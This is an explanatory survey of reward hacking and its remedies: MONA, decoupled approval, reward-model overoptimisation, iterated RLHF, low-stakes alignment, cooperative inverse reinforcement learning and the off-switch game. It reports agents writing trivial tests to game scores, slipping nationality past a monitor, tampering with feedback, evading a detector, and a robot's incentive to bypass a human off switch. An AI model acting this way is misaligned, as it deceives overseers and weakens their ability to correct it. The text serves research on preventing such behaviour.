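In the first task, test writing, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The researchers trained it ten times with each method, using different random seeds. They used 1,149 Python problems and kept 500 of them for evaluation. The agent first wrote ten tests, and an unchanging copy of the same model judged whether each was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers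 told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were hacking consistently. When asked for a program to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Across the ten seeds, the ordinary agents scored higher on the tests the agents had written, while the MONA agents did better on separate tests that the agents had never seen. The MONA agents also tried hacking strategies, but their training didn't reinforce them.

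The instruction to program badly makes this result somewhat artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it probably affected learning in subtle ways. The length penalty also favoured the trivial solution, since returning a list takes fewer characters than sorting it. Neither feature explains the difference between the methods, because both also applied to MONA.

In the second task, run with five seeds, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. The agent wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second copy of the model penalised any mention of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. It earned 1 for matching the answer in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the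 time. An honest agent could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA ended up at about that level. Ordinary training exceeded it with almost no penalties, which meant that hidden information about nationality was getting past the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

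The monitor had little influence on either method. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got a similar result. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of rewarding the final decision than about the effect of training against a monitor.

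The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one into the camera's line of sight. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The step penalties therefore total at most half a point, so getting the second box in always raises the agent's score.

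The researchers solved the grid exactly with value iteration, which calculates the best action for every position, and also trained neural networks on it ten times with each training method. They calculated the approval reward from how well an agent that pushed in only one box could expect to do from each position. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for the neural networks from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. Heath did not retrain the networks at full length, so these figures confirm what the original experiment recorded but do not independently replicate it.

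An agent might avoid the camera trick only because it never discovers the trick. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the trick and began pushing in a single box, in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, but the test used a nearly ideal rater, whose approval was based on a perfect solution to a tiny environment.

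### Horizons between one step and the whole task

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are the two ends of a range. In between, developers can count immediate rewards for a fixed number of steps, M, and then add the rater's judgment of where the agent has ended up. Unlike discounting alone, this gives full or nearly full weight to the next few rewards and none to any after step M.

On the camera grid, longer horizons generally made the agent better at getting a box into the hole, but also more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the rater's approval reward, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, and larger errors increased the horizon it needed. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking.

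Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. It also hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. This fits MONA's design, in which the short horizon discourages hacking while approval makes the agent competent.

In a modified grid, the agent had to put one, two or three boxes in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes this required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to block the camera. A developer could in principle use this to choose the longest safe horizon, but they would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes, which nobody knows for an undiscovered hack.

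Looking further ahead doesn't always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent chooses the first path and ends with 91, while a two-step agent chooses the second, which is ahead after two steps, and ends with −91. An agent can likewise stumble into the first half of a long hack because that half happens to bring reward in the short term. The theorem rules out an incentive to prepare the hack, but it doesn't guarantee that the hack never happens. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since strategies that look good but are secretly bad tend to be hard to find by chance.

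### Tampering with the current rating

A short horizon gives no protection if the agent can change the rating of the action it is taking. Uesato and colleagues studied this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its score by pushing or throwing one of them.

Suppose an assistant can either answer a customer's question or break into the ratings database and add 1 to the next rating. The reviewer would rate answering 0.8 and the break-in 0.1. If the reviewer rates whichever action the assistant takes, the database records 0.8 for answering and 1.1 for the break-in, so one-step training reinforces the break-in.

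In decoupled approval, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the reviewer rates the other. Let *p* be the probability that the agent carries out the break-in. The average recorded rating is 0.8 + *p* for answering and 0.1 + *p* for breaking in. Answering stays 0.7 ahead however often the agent tampers, because the chance of a break-in is the same whichever action is rated. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be if nobody could tamper with the ratings.

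Having the reviewer rate each proposal before the agent acts is a simpler way to get the same protection, but then the agent has to wait for the reviewer every time. With decoupling, the ratings can come in later.

The experiment compared the methods in a task where the agent could gather small apples and then unlock a door to a larger apple. The approval figures below are for the policy-gradient versions.

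| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement came from shortening the horizon. One-step agents threw a block if they came across one while gathering apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed the reward for throwing blocks.

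Uesato and colleagues also tried training an ordinary agent with a detector that penalised tampering. The detector caught nearly all the tampering by an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. All these figures are averages over two seeds. The approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards, and human reviewers would make mistakes that this network didn't.

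The proof also assumes that tampering raises or lowers every action's rating by the same amount. An agent that manipulates Hugh, as in the previous section, breaks that assumption by raising some of his scores and lowering others. Drawing the rated action independently can't cancel that change. Decoupling also doesn't help with a false promise about a battery, because the customer rates the misleading words themselves and gives them five stars without anybody touching the ratings database.

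### What stays possible with a one-step horizon

Single-step reward hacking is therefore the most obvious gap in these methods. In the test-writing task, a MONA agent could write demanding tests and then write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from flattering a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for a rater to judge accurately. This gets harder as agents become more capable, because they can do more damage in one step. The researchers don't know how short a step would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

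The second limit is that MONA can miss good ideas that nobody recognises in advance. In 2016, top players thought the Go program AlphaGo had blundered with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. After the game, they realised the move was brilliant. A rater who judged it when AlphaGo played it would have marked it down, and MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, that would be a clear loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. In tasks with flawed rewards, an incomprehensible move that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

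The third limit is that a model can have goals that come from outside this stage of training. MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn multi-step hacks, but language models also keep much of what they learned in earlier training. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a developer deliberately gives a model a certain character, and the model may then pursue a hack that suits the character even if no reward encouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo for this point. Ngo had also worked on decoupled approval and published a wider critique of myopic training in 2020.

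Ngo argued that a one-step training signal doesn't produce an agent that thinks one step ahead. If a rater scores each action by its long-term value, an agent that plans will predict those scores better than one that doesn't. He also showed that any set of one-step ratings M can be turned into a reward that leads to the same behaviour under full-horizon training:

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s′*, *a′*)

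The formula takes the rating for the current action and subtracts the highest discounted rating available in the next state. In the corridor, with γ = 1, each step forward now earns 0, except the last, which earns 1, and each step back earns −1. A full-horizon agent that adds up these rewards goes straight to the goal. The conversion also works for the two-step programming example, because it deducts the points that trivial tests make available for the code.

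So a horizon of one step isn't the only way to avoid counting the future twice, but it is much the simplest, because the conversion requires developers to know the best rating the agent could get next. Ngo accepted that the two methods can also lead to different behaviour if the agent can tamper with its feedback. A full-horizon agent would then head for an unusually high score from many steps away, while a one-step agent would respond to it only on arrival.

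Ngo's main practical objection was that rating one step at a time is too hard for the rater. People could train AlphaGo by recognising who had won. To train it with approval, they would have had to understand the merits of each move, which he thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. For the same reason, he doubted that myopic training would stop an agent from manipulating people. He imagined a system that writes a best-selling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the rater must predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction would include the propaganda. If the predicted propaganda influenced the rater, they would reward the first step of the plan. A rater who couldn't predict the book in that much detail might also be unable to train a competent novelist.

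Defenders of myopic training answered that people can reject a dangerous action when they see it, and that small errors in approval are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward. They also hoped that AI assistance could keep the rater ahead of the agent. Ngo replied that a person who notices a dangerous action could just as well penalise it under full-horizon training.

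The MONA experiments give the defenders some support in the case where the person notices nothing. The ratings that a model gave the tests never reflected how much the tests covered, and ordinary training exploited this, while MONA did not. But two-step tasks and a small grid require little foresight from a rater, so the experiments leave Ngo's objection about long, difficult projects largely untested.

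### When the advice against MONA might change

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train current systems with MONA. They considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low-risk, to justify the loss in performance. They thought developers could still expect to notice and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and should improve monitoring first.

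Farquhar and colleagues expected monitoring to become less useful as agents improved, especially if developers also trained against the monitor. An agent rewarded for making money might learn to send phishing emails, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. Continued full-horizon training could then teach the agent to disguise the code rather than stop phishing. Under MONA, disguising it would earn no extra approval, even from a rater who had never thought of the possibility. Their advice therefore included an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all.

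One reason for the 2025 advice was that the systems were weak and used in low-risk settings. That reason would not apply to agents that could do serious harm before anybody stopped them. For example, it would no longer hold if a group of agents broke into a real company's computers during a cybersecurity evaluation to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The other reason, that people can notice reward hacking and correct it, might still partly hold. Monitoring that identified the culprits a week later could be enough to correct the model, but it would not have prevented the break-in. Developers of such agents would then have a stronger case for at least testing MONA, and for accepting some loss of performance if it worked.

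Even so, the break-in wouldn't show that MONA could have prevented it. The behaviour might have come from rewards in earlier training, habits learned from human text, or the agents' reasoning about the task. Agents that had learned to hack rewards would be expected to take an interest in the scorer, but that interest wouldn't prove that they had learned to do so. To find out whether MONA would have helped, researchers would have to train a comparable set of agents with it and run the same evaluation on them. The result would also depend on the size of the steps. If developers gave one score to a whole session of hacking, every stage of the attack would fall within a single step, and MONA wouldn't stop training from reinforcing early actions for their later results.

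It is also unclear whether MONA prevents collusion between agents. Theorem 3.1 is about one agent's influence over its own later states and rewards, and the published experiments each involve a single agent. Farquhar and colleagues did try a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. With ordinary training, the agents tried several forms of collusion, including hinting at how much they could afford, but always went back to competing. Neither method produced lasting collusion, so the experiment couldn't establish whether MONA prevents it.

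## What a learned reward model adds, and the errors it brings

The MONA experiments used no human raters. Substitutes are common because reinforcement learning uses far more scores than people can supply. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots, contractors compared 700 pairs of clips for each task, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a network trained on that feedback scored the rest.

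Work on language models can involve even more scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had reward models score 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. At four seconds a reply, one person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to rate them, and most people would need longer than that to read and judge a long answer.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

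A reward model gives each reply a number, *r*, but raters usually just say which of two replies they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It treats the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* as the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))

If two outputs have equal reward scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

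Developers fit the network by adjusting it to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose 100 customers compare the false promise about the laptop battery with the honest answer, and 73 prefer the promise. The network first scores both replies 0, so it predicts an even split. Each vote for the promise raises its lead over the honest answer, and each vote for the honest answer lowers that lead, in proportion to the probability the network gave to the opposite choice. At first that probability is 0.5 for every vote, so the 73 votes outweigh the 27, and the lead grows. When the lead reaches about 1, the network predicts that 73% will prefer the promise, and the votes' effects cancel out because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73.

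A learned reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it can score replies that nobody has compared, but it can also score them wrongly. Raters make mistakes too, even when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps one such mistake from distorting the fit.

### Two gaps

The network in this example predicts the customers' ratings perfectly, but a system trained on it would still make the false promise. Errors can arise because the predictor mispredicts the rater or because the rater misjudges what is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that their experiments measure only the first kind of error.

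Having a person rate every reply as the system produces it removes the error a reward model makes in predicting ratings. It doesn't reduce the difference between what raters approve of and what is good. That difference comes from raters' biases and mistakes, and from what they can't see, so another rating from the same customer at the same checkout has the same fault. Giving raters better information could reduce the difference, but it would help just as much when a reward model learns from their ratings.

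### Choosing the best-looking of many

Small prediction errors matter more once a system searches for high scores. Suppose 100 replies are equally good, each with a true score of 0, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will average about 2.5, so a system that picks the top-scoring reply will seem to have made a large improvement when it has made none. With 10,000 replies, the apparent gain rises to about 3.9, still with no real gain. Asking people to rate the chosen reply would expose the error, since on average they would rate it no higher than the others.

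When replies do differ in quality, selection finds some quality along with the error. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the predicted gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If both have a variance of 1, half the gain is real. The best-looking of 100 replies then has a predicted score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. Searching harder is still worthwhile here, even though the predictions become more and more inflated.

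Under these assumptions, real quality never falls as the predicted score rises, so a fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame replies that are unlike any the raters compared. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The system then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra words no longer help.

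### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the rater and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the scores from both the small model and the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

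They plotted the scores against *d*, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed since the start of training. Two methods of optimisation gave two formulas for the gold score:

- Best-of-*n*, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

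Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, equivalent to choosing from about 1,400 replies. The gain falls back to zero when *d* is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

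Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

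Direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the language model using stored comparisons and no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The algorithms still have to extrapolate from old comparisons to new replies. Ratings are direct enough to close the first gap only if a person judges what the system is producing now.

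### Larger reward models and graders that follow rules

More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In their 2026 experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest real reward. That highest reward grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%.

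The same curve fitted all three sizes of reward model, and it still fitted reasonably well when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Their explanation applies the best-of-many calculation again, this time to real quality. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies. With no information about any others, the system can at most find the best of those 2M, and the expected best of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The theory treats replies as unrelated, although a real network can generalize from one reply to another. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the system move further from its starting point as M grows, with the allowed KL divergence rising in line with log M.

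*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better-designed rewards each reduced hacking, and that combining them reduced it most. At 32 billion parameters, with the better reward and clean data, the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training. Suppose one reward model ranks three replies perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The system improves slowly because the best reply earns hardly more than the worst. A less accurate model that gives the best reply 1 and the others 0 could train it faster, even though it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

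Some developers use graders that apply written rules. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, and turns them into rewards. Ordinary reward models often depend on much simpler features, such as length. In an earlier experiment that *AutoRule* cites, training a language model only to write longer replies worked about as well as training it on a learned reward model.

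Written rules help developers see what they are rewarding, but a grader can still misapply them. If it wrongly passes 1% of bad replies and the system tries 1,000 bad replies, about ten will pass, and training will reinforce them. Developers therefore can't tell from a grader's accuracy on ordinary replies how often it will err against a system that is searching for its mistakes.

### A good fit can still produce a bad policy

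Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still lead to a policy that falls short of the best one. They assumed that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With more comparisons, the fitted reward gets closer to the true one on the kinds of comparison in the data. But they constructed a problem with four possible actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best possible reward, however many comparisons there are.

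A hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons shows how such a failure can happen. In 999 of them, raters choose between two ordinary replies. In the last one, a rude reply beats an ordinary reply because the rater clicks the wrong button. The rude reply has won its only comparison, so the best fit gives it the highest score the model allows. The network fits the data extremely well, but a system that maximises its score is rude every time. A million comparisons wouldn't help if only one included the rude reply.

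How much reward the policy can lose depends on the largest prediction error among the actions it could choose. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the system can at worst overrate its chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses the largest error in this way to bound the loss from maximising a fitted reward, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for best-of-*n* that also grows with the largest error. A low training error shows only that predictions are good on average for the replies raters compared.

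One remedy is pessimism, which subtracts more from a reply's score when there is less evidence about it. The rude reply appeared in only one comparison, so its score would drop a lot. Zhu and colleagues proved that in their four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so 100 times as many comparisons would cut the shortfall to a tenth.

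*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) explains that the right deduction can be difficult and resource-intensive to work out for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is a rough substitute, since it keeps replies close to those that raters have seen. The 2022 experiments, in which the penalty did no better than stopping early, suggest that the substitute is very rough. Another option is to pick replies at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* found that this can reduce overoptimisation when the reward model is weak.

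### Asking people again

Ratings go out of date during training because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, they describe an older version of the system. This mismatch can make the new version worse. Developers can deal with this by asking people to compare the system's latest outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

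Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much repeated rounds would help. If developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with fresh ratings for each, the real reward is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, while going from three to four adds only 0.29β*d*. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh ratings don't reduce the part of the error that α represents.

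Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. They ran four rounds, collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. After one round, optimising far enough drove the rater's score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and nothing they tried eliminated overoptimisation.

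Wolf and colleagues found that fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Reward models with 160 million parameters also did better than those with 70 million. The safest approach was to restart the language model from its original version each round. When they continued from the latest version, the language model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer reward model.

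Developers also have to decide which outputs people should compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward and has people compare a trusted reference policy with a policy trained on the current version of the reward. If the trained policy exploits a flaw in the reward, people can see this in the comparisons and mark it down. Under certain assumptions, this method's worst-case losses are within a constant factor of those for an earlier method that chooses the most uncertain comparisons.

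### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In his essay *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers situations where a handful of decisions can't matter much. People care only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Suppose a new kind of customer starts coming to the laptop shop and the assistant gives them bad advice. Reviewers mark the advice down, the shop retrains the assistant, and the advice improves. Nobody had to anticipate these customers, and the shop lost only a few sales in the meantime. Much everyday chat is like this, which is why OpenAI could withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

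In his formal version, Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to the order of ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can gain or lose, *k* is the delay, in decisions, before new data affects the system, and T is the total number of decisions. If one decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions, the total loss is $1,000 × √T, ignoring a constant factor. That averages $10 per decision after 10,000 decisions, which is no better than the worst case, and 10 cents per decision after 100 million.

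Christiano gets this limit by adding up the loss from each decision, assuming the system behaves perfectly afterwards. A standard theorem then gives the √T for convex training problems, where downhill steps can't get stuck short of the lowest point. Training neural networks isn't a convex problem, but Christiano argues that a similar limit should still hold if the comparison is with the best model that training can find. He says the experiments he knows of broadly fit this view. Wolf and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their system sometimes still behaved badly after the reward model had improved.

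The argument fails if one decision can do too much damage. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, a low rating can change its later behavior but can't restore the data. The argument also fails if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, because people might then be unable to retrain them. Christiano's definition of low stakes rules out both cases, and he presents low-stakes alignment as one part of the alignment problem to solve first.

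Delayed feedback can turn a small error into a large one. If customers take three weeks to discover a bad battery, the assistant can keep making the false promise for three weeks before any rating reflects it, and some consequences take years to appear.

Christiano also warns that serious harm can build up through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Each change might be small enough to meet the low-stakes condition and still get a good rating. His proof assumes a perfect objective, so continual retraining can correct a predictor that no longer matches its raters' judgments, but not the raters' own mistakes. If the shop collects new ratings at the checkout every evening, its predictor will become more accurate about how much customers like the false promise.

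### Advantages that survive prediction

Training on approval keeps some of its advantages when a network replaces the human rater. With a one-step horizon, the AI still isn't rewarded for setting up later scores, as in the MONA experiments with model judges. The score can also still reflect long-term consequences if the human raters considered them and the network has learned to predict their ratings.

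Some of the safety that Christiano hoped for depends on people continuing to look at what the system does. He expected Hugh to notice careless work and reject a repugnant plan. A network trained once on Hugh's old ratings will reliably reject such a plan only if those ratings contained enough information about plans of that kind, and a system that searches for high scores will tend to find plans the ratings didn't cover. Fresh ratings give Hugh a chance to judge those plans himself. If he rates them before the system acts, he can also prevent harm that later retraining couldn't undo.

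Long-horizon training can use fresh ratings too, as Christiano and colleagues did with games and robots. This protects a system from a reward model's old errors but still rewards it for setting up later scores. Training on short-term approval with a reward model fitted only once removes that incentive but leaves the system exposed to the model's errors. Developers can combine fresh ratings with a one-step horizon, but this takes much more human time, and what the rater approves of can still differ from what is good.

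## Inferring what people want instead of what they approve

Value learning treats ratings, purchases, complaints and anything else a person does as evidence of what that person wants. A five-star rating for the false promise about the battery suggests that the customer wants a cheap laptop that lasts all day, but it is poor evidence that the promise was good.

### From watching people to cooperating with them

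Inverse reinforcement learning works back from a person's behaviour to a reward function, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in giving a robot the inferred reward function as its own. The first is that a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

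The second flaw is that somebody who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A better one would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The usual assumption that the person behaves optimally rules out such lessons, because they don't make the coffee any faster.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of θ, and updates it as the person acts.

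In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person maximizing the value of their own two items makes two staples. A robot that assumes the person chooses this way will conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot takes this as a sign of a nearly even preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

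Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watched a demonstration on a grid and then took over. Across 500 sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those that just collected the most reward. The robot did best when it modeled the person as good at the task but not perfect.

These games are hard to solve at any realistic size. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduces the computation exponentially and doesn't assume that the person is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) went much further, with an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have in mind. It helped real players build houses it had never seen in training. When a player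 started a roof, the assistant could work out its structure and finish it while the player built something else. This is good evidence that a system can infer a complicated goal from behaviour, although a house plan is much easier to infer than what somebody wants from their medical treatment.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a range from narrow to ambitious value learning. A narrow value learner infers what a person is trying to do in the near term, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their short-term aims with very different ones. An ambitious value learner infers what the person wants overall, including in the distant future. It could keep pursuing their goals after their death and might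 spend years on projects they would never have chosen.

Approval can fall at various points between narrow and ambitious value learning. Like narrow value learning, it concerns the next action, and a rating at the checkout reflects little beyond what Hugh wants at that moment. But his rating after long reflection could reflect everything he cares about. Christiano suggests defining an outcome's value by how a person would judge it after extensive deliberation, which would bring approval close to ambitious value learning. Approval and value learning still differ when Hugh would misjudge the action that best serves his wants, because only a value learner would take that action.

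Christiano thought ambitious value learning was very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many such cases. Narrow value learning looked more tractable, but it seemed to give up the benefits of plans people would never have thought of. He argued in response that people have some clear near-term wants with very broad consequences, such as staying in control of their AI systems and gaining resources. A narrow value learner could use all its ingenuity to pursue those, provided it had learned a reliable concept of control.

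Both kinds can use facts that the person lacks. Suppose the laptop customer mentions a winter job on a building site, and the assistant knows that the cheaper laptop's battery fails in the cold. A customer who doesn't know this can't account for it in a rating, but an assistant that has inferred that the customer wants a working laptop can recommend a different one. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argued more generally that a system that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

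### A reason to accept being switched off

A system that overrules people for their own good sounds dangerous. One answer is that a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three choices: act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the person can switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, and switching off has a utility of 0.

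Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 7. The person's decision gives the robot information it doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

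But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, so the robot should wait as long as *e* is below about 46%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. A completely certain robot should wait only for someone who never errs.

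Sometimes this is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will treat a competent adult the same way. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², they calculated the advantage of waiting:

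Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly π responds to the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is the expected loss if the person presses the switch at random.

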